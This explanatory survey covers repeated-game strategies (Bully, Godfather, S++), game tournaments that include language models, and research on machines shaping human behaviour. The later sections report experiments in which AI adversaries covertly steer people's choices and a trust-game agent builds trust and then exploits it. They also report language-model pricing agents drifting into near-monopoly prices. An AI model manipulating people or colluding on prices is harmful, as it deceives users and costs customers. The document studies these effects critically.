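### A leader that cooperates with its own kind

In chicken, Godfather earns 3 per round with a copy of itself and close to 3 with a learner. But Bully never accepts Godfather's offer, so Godfather keeps punishing and both earn 1.

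| Player's payoff | Partner is Bully | Partner is Godfather | Partner is a learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bully | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Godfather | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Learner | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

If everyone plays Godfather, nobody gains by switching. A lone Bully would earn 1 instead of 3. A lone learner would do as well as the Godfathers, but if learners became more common, they would sometimes meet each other and earn only 2.5.

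However, Godfather has trouble spreading when it is rare among Bullies. In a population of two-thirds Bullies and one-third learners, a single Godfather would earn 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 1.67, less than the 1.83 that everyone else earns. Either population can therefore persist, even though players in the first earn much more.

### Who gives way first

Littman and Stone expect two clever players who can change roles in chicken to end up in a "meta-game of chicken", in which each delays learning for as long as possible. A player that learns quickly discovers that giving way is better than crashing, and its slower partner then gets the better role.

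In a game of 100 rounds, a player who gives way at once earns 150. If it holds out for n rounds until its partner gives way, it earns n + 3.5 · (100 − n), which is more than 150 if n is below 80. It would therefore be worth crashing 79 times to win the remaining 21 rounds. But if both players reason this way, they may crash for most of the game.

*Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) describes how S++ limits this kind of contest. S++ estimates the highest payoff that each of its strategies can reasonably achieve, and considers only strategies whose estimate reaches its aspiration level. That level starts at the highest estimate and moves 1% of the way towards S++'s actual payoff after each round.

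Suppose the aspiration level starts at 3.5 and every round is a crash that pays 1. After n rounds the level is 1 + 2.5 × 0.99ⁿ. It falls below 3 after 23 rounds, so the program can then try mutual cooperation. It takes about 160 rounds to fall to 1.5, the payoff from giving way. This order helps explain why two copies of S++ first try to bully each other and then cooperate, as Crandall and colleagues found.

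High aspirations can lower a program's payoffs when its partner is a Bully. Crandall added the same rule to an older program, EEE, which mostly picks whichever strategy has earned the most so far. The rule improved EEE's results overall but worsened them over the first 100 rounds against Bully, because the aspiration level had to fall a long way before the program could choose its best reply.

### When leaders disagree about what is fair

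Two leaders that both aim for a fair deal can still clash if they choose different ones. Suppose two programs run a joint project. In each round, each program proposes plan A, proposes plan B, or refuses to work. Plan A gives the first program a payoff of 6 and the second a payoff of 2, while plan B gives each of them 3. Both get 0 unless they propose the same plan.

Either program can hold the other to 0 by refusing, so both plans beat the security levels and Godfather could aim for either. Plan A has the higher total and product of gains, while plan B gives equal payoffs. If the first program aims for A and the second for B, their proposals don't match in the first round. Each treats this as a rejected offer and refuses to work in the next round. After that, neither ever sees its plan proposed by the other, so both refuse forever.

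A more lenient leader may not solve the problem. SPaM wouldn't punish the mismatch, but it can't learn to accept the other plan either.

In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton and Riché treat this as a problem for the people or organisations that deploy the programs, whom they call principals. In their learning game, each principal chooses a learning algorithm and receives the average reward its agent earns over the long run. Two algorithms form a learning equilibrium if neither principal could do better by deploying a different one. There are usually many such equilibria, and principals who choose separately may pick algorithms that don't work well together.

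Clifton and Riché therefore want principals to agree beforehand on a welfare function, a rule for ranking outcomes. In the example above, the principals could agree to maximise their total payoff, which selects plan A, or the lower of their two payoffs, which selects plan B. They would also have to agree on what each principal really wants. If the second principal falsely reported that plan B was worth 6 to it, plan B would have the higher total.

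The learning tit-for-tat algorithm learns the behaviour that maximises the agreed welfare function. It also checks whether its partner's moves look like those of an agent learning the same thing. If they don't, it punishes the partner for one episode of 20 rounds. The designer has to decide how strict this check should be, since a stricter check catches more occasional defections but may also lead the algorithm to punish harmless exploration.

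Clifton and Riché studied that decision by making it a learning game. The base game was a 4,000-round prisoner's dilemma with an average payoff of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. One principal deployed learning tit-for-tat and chose its strictness. The other could deploy the same algorithm or an exploiter, which simulates the check and defects when it expects to pass. The table shows the four combinations that matter most, with the first principal's payoff first.

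| | Second agent is strict learning tit-for-tat | Second agent is an exploiter expecting a lenient check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent uses a strict check | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| First agent uses a lenient check | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.41, −0.98 |

In the only equilibrium of the full game, the first principal usually chooses the lenient check, and the second deploys the exploiter 12% of the time. The exact percentages are unreliable because they depend on payoff differences of 0.07 and 0.08, while the standard errors are as large as 0.1. Exploitation also faded in longer play, where every version of learning tit-for-tat reached mutual cooperation with every version of the exploiter.

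The experiments did not test the clash between plans A and B, because both agents used the same welfare function. The agents could also announce when they were punishing, and neither punished while being punished, so they couldn't get stuck retaliating against each other.

### Tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma

In a tournament, every strategy meets many partners, some of which also lead. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs to play the prisoner's dilemma. In his first tournament, 14 entries and a random player played 200-round matches. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points per match, or about 2.5 per round. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, even though the entrants had seen the results of the first.

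Tit-for-tat won without outscoring any of its partners. It defects only in response to a defection, so it either ties a match or loses by at most 5 points. But it cooperated with most of the other leaders, while more aggressive entries did badly against each other.

*Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2012) reports a similar tournament with 19 strategies. An extortionate strategy won many of its matches but had a low total score. Winning a match adds little to the total if both players get only about 1 per round. A generous strategy, of the kind that Hilbe and colleagues later tested on people, had the highest total.

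Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in seven such tournaments. Most had two copies each of two language models and ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and several variants. After each of five phases, strategies that had scored above average became more common and the others rarer, so a successful strategy increasingly met copies of itself.

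The language models almost always survived. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative partners and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models cooperated more, which hurt them in hostile populations, and one of them died out in a tournament that Gemini dominated. Anthropic's Claude, which entered only the last tournament, was the most willing to return to cooperation after a defection, yet it outperformed OpenAI's model when the two met. These were all small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the differences may not hold for current ones.

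Payne and Alloui-Cros also varied the chance that a match would end after each round. At 10% or 25%, a partner of tit-for-tat does best by cooperating. At 75%, the average match lasts only 1.3 rounds and defection scores higher, so even a perfectly clear threat can't work. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) ran another tournament, using Axelrod's payoffs and repeating each pairing 20 times. The language models won more matches, and by larger margins, as the number of rounds increased.

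### Tournaments across many games

Bully gains nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, so that game is a poor test of it. Researchers have compared leaders and followers across many games. *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games* (Bouzy and Métivier, 2010) used random payoffs and repeatedly eliminated the weakest entrant. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2014) used 13 families of games, including price competition and wars of attrition. Crandall's 2014 study included a tournament of eight algorithms, and Crandall and colleagues later compared 25.

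| Tournament | Entrants | Games | Rounds | How leaders did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouzy and Métivier | 12 | Random games with three actions per player | 100,000 | Bully came 7th |
| Zawadzki and colleagues | 11 | 600 games with 2 to 10 actions per player | 100,000, with the last 10,000 scored | A strategy like Bully was among the best in 7 of 13 families |
| Crandall | 8 | 50 random games with three actions per player | 50,000 | Godfather led over the first 100 rounds, but others had overtaken it by 1,000 |
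| Crandall and colleagues | 25 | All 144 types of game with two actions per player | 100, 1,000 or 50,000 | Bully came 3rd, 2nd and 1st by average payoff, and Godfather 11th, 14th and 22nd |

(Bully shared its places in the last tournament. It tied for first with S++, which ranked first at all three lengths.)

The strategies called Bully differed between studies. Zawadzki and colleagues' tournament used a version called "determined", which repeats its part of the single-round Nash equilibrium that gives it the highest payoff. Unlike Littman and Stone's Bully, it would therefore never play an inferior action to influence its partner. The Bully in Crandall's 2014 study aims for the best outcome it can enforce and punishes refusal, so in the prisoner's dilemma it aims for mutual cooperation. Crandall also led the 2018 comparison, so the Bully there was probably similar, which may have contributed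 to its high rank.

Followers' rankings also varied widely. Q-learning had the highest average in Zawadzki and colleagues' tournament (0.714 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.480 for random play) but came ninth in Bouzy and Métivier's. Different settings may explain some of this, but the games, the length of play and the other entrants all affect the results.

### How much the players' interests conflict

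Bouzy and Métivier also ran separate tournaments for games where both players always get the same payoff and for games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Bully came third out of 12 in the first kind of game, averaging 7.39 on a scale from −9 to 9, about the same as the winner's 7.34. In the second kind, it came tenth and averaged −1.44, while the winner averaged 0.01.

When the players' interests match, a partner that adapts to Bully also helps Bully, and the same outcome is best for two Bullies. Being predictable is a weakness in games where interests are opposed, as it was for fictitious play in matching pennies.

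Leaders clash directly in few of the 144 types of game in Crandall and colleagues' comparison. The types cover every way that two players can rank four outcomes without ties, counting games that differ only in how the actions are labelled as the same. In 36 of them, both players have the same favourite outcome. Only 9 have two equilibria without randomising and players who disagree about which is better, as in chicken. Leaders can clash in other games too, but an average over all 144 gives little weight to the situation where two Bullies do each other the most harm.

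### How long they play

Bully rose from third to first in longer games, as one would expect if many of its partners need time to learn to give way. Godfather's ranking fell, and Crandall and colleagues explain that strategies like it do well in prisoner's dilemmas but don't adapt effectively to their partners in long games. Fictitious play, a fast-learning follower, fell from second to fourteenth.

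Bouzy and Métivier found the opposite pattern for Bully, which ranked highest in games of 100 rounds. Several learners in their tournament kept improving for thousands of rounds and overtook it. More time therefore helps a leader teach slow partners, but it also lets rival learners improve. In very long games, the result depends on which effect is larger among the entrants.

In the first 100 rounds of Crandall's 2014 tournament, Godfather earned slightly more than S++, helped by having computed its target before the game began, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.194). By 1,000 rounds, S++ was earning more than Godfather or Bully.

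That early advantage requires accurate information about the partner. When Crandall added random errors to each player's knowledge of the other's payoffs, Godfather and Bully earned substantially less, even over the first 100 rounds. S++ lost only a little, because it prepares several targets and can drop one that doesn't work.

### Who else enters

Zawadzki and colleagues used their results to treat the choice of algorithm as a game, much like the choice of roles in chicken. Each player picks one of the 11 algorithms and receives that algorithm's average payoff against the other player's choice. To allow for chance, they repeated the analysis on 10,000 random samples of their data. In 90.2% of the samples, the only equilibrium in which neither player randomised was for both to choose Q-learning. In the other 9.8%, one player chose Q-learning in equilibrium and the other chose determined,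 which resembles Bully.

In seven of the 13 families of games, two determined players were in equilibrium, so neither could gain by switching to a follower. Across all the games, however, the determined strategy earned less with a copy of itself than with most other partners. Q-learning did better with a copy of itself than with other algorithms.

The 2018 comparison tested the same problem with a simulated population in which higher-scoring algorithms became more common over 10,000 generations. Bully came 7th when games lasted 100 rounds, 3rd at 1,000 rounds and 2nd at 50,000, while S++ came first each time. Since S++ learns to give way to Bully in chicken, its success may allow some Bullies to persist in the population. But Bully's ranking by its worst result against any partner fell from 7th to 20th as the games got longer, so it does very badly with some partners despite its high average.

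Programs that can both lead and follow don't always choose the right role. In Grab the Dollar, one of Zawadzki and colleagues' game families, fictitious play and determined were both among the best algorithms, but AWESOME and an early program by Powers and Shoham, which switch between strategies similar to those two, were not. Crandall argues that a program should keep evaluating its leading and following strategies throughout the game, instead of trying one after another as Manipulator does. *Hedging Algorithms and Repeated Matrix Games* (Bouzy, Métivier and Pellier, 2018) also supports combining strategies. In its experiments, well-chosen programs that select among several learning algorithms did better on average than all the earlier algorithms tested.

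## What can go wrong when machines shape human behaviour?

The programs in these tournaments could only take points from each other, but a machine that leads a person badly can do real harm. The remaining dispute is therefore whether machines should lead people even where they can.

There is a reasonable case that machines should shape human behaviour, because people often fail to cooperate when left to themselves. People can also take advantage of a machine that never leads, as human drivers did with the cautious self-driving car on the one-lane bridge.

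### Helping a group to cooperate

The best evidence in favour comes from McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*. They placed people in groups of 16 and linked each person to some of the others. In every round, a player could pay 0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour 0.10. A player whose four neighbours all cooperate earns 0.20 by cooperating too, but 0.40 by defecting, so the game is a many-player prisoner's dilemma.

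After each round, a "social planner" recommended links to make or break, and the players concerned could accept or refuse. McKee and colleagues trained an agent for this role on simulated players, whose behaviour they had fitted to that of real groups. They then compared it with three simpler planners. Cooperation started at 69.5% on average, and this is where it stood after 15 rounds:

| Planner | Final cooperation rate |
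| --- | --- |
| Never changes the links | 42.8% |
| Recommends changes at random | 57.0% |
| Separates cooperators from defectors | 61.2% |
| Trained agent | 77.7% |

The third planner punishes defectors by cutting them off. The trained agent was more forgiving. It broke up links between defectors but kept connecting defectors to cooperators, especially in the early rounds. A typical defector therefore had a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated. Defectors never earned less on average than cooperators, so the agent didn't rely on a threat like Godfather's. McKee and colleagues suggest that people may have cooperated out of fairness or conformity with their neighbours.

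A simple rule that copied this pattern worked about as well with 14 new groups. Cooperation fell under two other planners that created at least as many links but didn't favour cooperative neighbourhoods. The benefit therefore came from who was linked to whom, and people can read and check the rule that produces it.

Unlike the leaders in earlier sections, this planner wasn't a player. Its training rewarded it for the group's earnings and the quality of its recommendations, so it had nothing to gain at the group's expense. People could also turn down its advice. McKee and colleagues think that future systems might let people opt out altogether, and that the communities affected should have a say in who directs the systems.

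### Influencing a partner who hasn't agreed to it

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained an agent to guide a partner without asking. They used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The agent learned only from recordings of people playing with each other.

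In one task, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. None of the recordings showed a player deliberately getting a partner to deliver the soup, but in some, a player put a plate on a counter, and in others, a player picked up a nearby plate. Q-learning can connect the two because a nearby plate often leads to a delivery and so has a high value, which makes putting a plate near the partner more valuable too. The trained agent put a plate near its partner, and in one game the partner dropped an onion to pick it up.

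In a second experiment, soups made only with tomatoes earned double. The agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from recent moves. It blocked the way to the onions while the partner was heading for them, and went back to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes.

Hong and colleagues tested their agents with ten people. The agents scored higher than ones that imitated the recorded players, and the scores rose during each game. With a scripted partner that always fetched onions, all the agents in the second experiment scored about the same, which suggests that the advantage came from changing what people did. However, ten people is a small sample, and making soup is a simple task.

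The influence helped because the agent had correct information about which soup was worth more. An agent with the wrong information would block the better ingredient just as effectively. Hong and colleagues warn about this, citing recommender systems that optimize for the wrong objective and waste people's time.

### Steering people towards a chosen action

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, set out to steer people against their interests. Their method has three steps:

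1. Train a neural network on records of people's choices until it can predict what a person will do next.
2. Train a second program, the adversary, to steer this simulated person towards a target.
3. Use the adversary on real people.

In the first experiment, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw whether their choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, so neither was better overall. Even so, 157 participants chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time.

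The adversary managed this by controlling which rewards people saw. It mostly put rewards on the target when a person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square. For example, some simulated players tended to return to the target the round after they tried the other square and found nothing. The adversary placed the other square's reward in that round, so they would miss it.

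These tactics depend on an accurate model of the partner. An adversary trained on Q-learners got them to choose its target 73% of the time, but the simulated people chose it only 58% of the time. When an adversary trained on the simulated people played against Q-learners, they chose its target only 55% of the time.

The second experiment tested attention by asking participants to press a key when they saw a common symbol and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols, and it had no access to participants' responses. It spread the rare symbols over the 350 trials but put more of them towards the end, when people make more mistakes. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

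The third experiment was a repeated game in which the machine was a player. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them with the machine. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the machine decided how much to pay back. If a person invested 10 units, the machine received 30, and repaying a third of that left both players with 20.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained two versions of the machine. One maximised its own earnings. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and paid back nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a machine that acted at random. The other tried to equalise the two players' total earnings. It also built trust at first, but then repaid in proportion to what people invested, and it left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either the earnings-maximising machine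 or the random one.

The same training method therefore produced either exploitation or fairness, depending on the objective. In the first two experiments, the adversary had more power than an ordinary player because it controlled the rewards or the order of events. The trust game is closer to the repeated games in earlier sections because the machine could influence people only through its own moves. It still profited from their trust.

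### When influence becomes manipulation

Almost any machine that deals with people influences them, so objecting to all influence would rule out a program that orders maths exercises to help a student learn. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss four criteria for telling manipulation apart from acceptable influence:

- Incentive: changing the person's behaviour or state of mind increases the reward that the system receives in training.
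- Intent: the system behaves as if it had planned how its actions would serve its objective, rather than influencing the person by accident.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the person ends up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

Bully, Godfather and the extortioner all meet the intent of the first criterion, since their designers chose each strategy for how the partner would respond. They differ more in how covert and harmful they are. The table compares what the partner earns by giving in to each strategy with two possible baselines.

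| | Bully in chicken | Godfather in the prisoner's dilemma | Extortion with a factor of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How easily the partner can see the strategy | Easily, since it repeats one action | Fairly easily, since it copies the partner | With difficulty, since it is partly random |
| Partner's payoff | 1.5 | 3 | 1.91 |
| Compared with mutual defection | +0.5 | +2 | +0.91 |
| Compared with mutual cooperation | −1.5 | 0 | −1.09 |

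Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be partly covert. When people know that someone is influencing them, they call it persuasion if those people agree to it and coercion if they don't. By this standard Bully coerces its partner, who can see what Bully is doing and correctly reasons that giving way is the smaller loss. Godfather also uses a threat, but it is closer to a bargain because its terms are equal and stating them openly makes it more effective.

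Extortion is harder to classify as either coercion or manipulation. It doesn't need to be secret, because cooperating is the partner's best response even when the partner knows the strategy. But a person who sees only an occasional defection may not realise that the machine will always keep three-quarters of the gains. Extortion would be coercive if the machine explained its terms, and manipulative if it let people believe they could earn an equal share.

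Extortion leaves the partner better off than mutual defection would but worse off than tit-for-tat would, so whether it counts as harm depends on the baseline. Carroll and colleagues describe the same difficulty with recommender systems, where nobody agrees on what a user's preferences would have been without the system. For a leader strategy, the fairest baseline is probably what the partner would have earned playing against the program the designer would otherwise have used.

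Influence can also be covert without being harmful. In the experiment with the two squares, the adversary steered people without their knowledge, but it may not have lowered their earnings, because it worked partly by rewarding them. The objection in that case is that people couldn't resist an influence they didn't know about.

Intent is the least clear of the four. Bully computes the partner's response to each action before choosing one, which looks like planning. An extortion program contains only four probabilities and does no planning, so the intent has to be its designer's. A trained shaper learns to exploit its partner because doing so raises its own payoff, though its designer may never have wanted this. Carroll and colleagues are mainly concerned with this last case. They add that training over a longer horizon creates more opportunities for manipulation. Shapers get their advantage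 from such a horizon.

One proposed remedy is to train a system as if its actions had no effect on the person. But this would also stop a leader from teaching cooperation. Without its shaping term, LOLA is the naive learner that ends up in mutual defection. A designer who wants a machine to lead well has to leave it some incentive to influence people, and choose its objective and limits carefully.

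### The cost of telling people

The simplest way to make influence less covert is to tell people that their partner is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, measured how much this reduces cooperation. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, about half with another person and half with the program S++. They gave about half of each group false information about whether their partner was a person or a machine.

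People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the program and 41% with other people. Cooperation between people declined as the game went on, while cooperation with the program stayed roughly constant. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a machine, which cancelled the program's advantage.

The difference was not significant in the first round but appeared in the second and third, whatever the partner had done before. Neither experience nor advice removed it. Another 190 participants were told that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but they cooperated no more than people who hadn't received this advice.

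The program's own learning may have made the loss worse. Its aspiration level fell further when people knew they were playing a program, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

Secrecy might therefore benefit both sides, since people who cooperated more also tended to earn more. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare this secrecy to orchestras auditioning musicians behind a screen to prevent prejudice. They concede that hiding a machine is harder to justify. Asking a person for permission to let a machine pass as human would reveal the machine, so people would have to agree in advance to a general policy that allowed it.

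The case for secrecy also assumes that the machine's goal is cooperation on fair terms. The person has no way to check this, and early generosity doesn't prove it, since the trust-game adversary also repaid generously at first. Disclosing more may be better. In the experiments described earlier, people cooperated more when a program stated its plans, although those studies didn't test whether this gain offsets the cooperation lost by revealing that the partner is a machine.

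### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies when the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The word "purposefully" is hard to apply to a machine that learned a technique in training. Before the Act was adopted, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* to identify purposeful manipulation by incentive, intent and covertness. They defined intent as a systematic process for reaching an objective, so the machine wouldn't need to reason as a person does, but accidental influence wouldn't count. They treated covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

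*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for intent elsewhere, including in the aims of the designer, the product or the user. Another test is whether the effect was foreseeable, as in negligence law. A company that trained a shaper to maximise profit from its customers could then hardly excuse itself by saying that nobody had programmed the exploitation.

Godfather would probably be lawful under Article 5, because it works best when people understand the offer, and they gain by accepting it. Bully can leave people worse off, but it acts openly and doesn't impair their judgement. The trust-game adversary is more likely to be prohibited, since it encouraged a false expectation and then profited from it. Losing the dollar or two per person at stake in the experiment is hardly significant harm, but losing savings to the same technique could be.

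### Higher prices without a threat

These criteria all concern the person the machine influences, but a leader can also harm people who aren't playing the game. When one seller's pricing program leads another's to set a high price, both sellers gain and their customers pay more.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove that a leader can keep prices high without threatening a price war, which is the familiar method and the one Godfather would use. In their main model, two sellers with no production costs set prices between 0 and 1, and the cheaper one makes the sale. If both compete, each undercuts the other until the price is close to zero.

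Suppose one seller, the follower, uses a no-regret learning rule, while the other, the leader, ignores its rival and draws its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in every round. If the follower charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. The follower therefore learns to charge 0.5, which maximises its average earnings at 0.25. The leader makes the sale whenever its price is lower, and earns 0.125 on average. Customers pay 0.375 on average instead of almost nothing.

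The leader can do better by choosing its probabilities carefully. Suppose it charges more than p with probability 0.37/p, for any p between 0.37 and 1:

| Follower's price | Chance that the leader's price is higher | Follower's average profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 92% | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 74% | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 49% | 0.37 |
| 0.98 | 38% | 0.37 |

The follower earns the same at every price in this range, so the leader only has to charge the maximum slightly more often for the follower's best response to be a price just below it. The leader then makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and also earns about 0.37. Customers pay about 0.74 on average, nearly three-quarters of what a monopolist would charge. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this figure numerically for up to 200 possible prices. They prove a much lower level for the general case, but it doesn't shrink towards zero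 as the price steps become finer.

The leader commits to a mixture, as in the section on Bully, but here the mixture is over prices. It gives up profit in every round, because it could slightly undercut the follower and earn almost 1. But if it kept doing so, the follower would learn to undercut it in turn. By keeping to its random prices, the leader teaches the follower that charging a high price is profitable.

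The leader never reacts to what the follower does, so it can't be making a threat. The follower earns far more than it would under competition, so it isn't being exploited either. If the follower has no swap regret, any gain either seller could make by switching algorithms shrinks to zero as the game gets longer.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, without a leader, two sellers who both use common no-regret rules, such as exponential weights, end up at competitive prices. Simulations in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) gave the same result over a million rounds. But that paper also shows that vanishing regret alone doesn't guarantee competitive prices, because some other pairs of no-regret learners can sustain high ones.

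*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) examines whether followers might also drift into high prices by ignoring their rivals' prices when they estimate demand, which some earlier work had suggested could be profitable. In the paper's model, two such sellers can end up almost anywhere between competitive and collusive prices if they experiment too little, but prices become competitive if they keep experimenting enough. A seller that tracks its rivals' prices earns more than one that doesn't, so every seller has a reason to track them, and prices again become competitive. All of these sellers charge what seems best for the current round, so the model doesn't cover a seller that sets out to lead.

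Language models can raise prices without being told to. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four sellers, each run by a small language model, set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. The models had to maximise long-run profit, and the prompt mentioned neither coordination nor undercutting. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. On a scale from competitive profit (0%) to monopoly profit (100%), markets of four Claude models reached 79%, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT markets gained nothing over competitive profit, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

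In mixed markets, Gemini acted as the leader. It opened with the highest price, and markets that included it were more collusive than markets where each of the same models competed only against copies of itself. But Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and took more of the sales. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only about one time in five. A leader that neither punishes its followers nor chooses its commitment carefully can therefore raise prices for everyone and earn the least. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so more capable models may behave differently.

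Current legal theory on competition focuses on explicit agreements between sellers, as Hartline explains, so high prices that arise in other ways are generally legal. A ban on algorithms that make threats would not catch a leader that only draws prices at random. Hartline helped develop another proposal, which is to check each seller's swap regret. If every seller's swap regret is low, prices must be competitive. The follower in the example would pass this test while charging nearly the monopoly price. The leader would fail because it earned only 0.37 per round when it could have earned almost 1 by undercutting. A regulator would therefore have to test every seller in the market, including any whose prices never respond to a rival.
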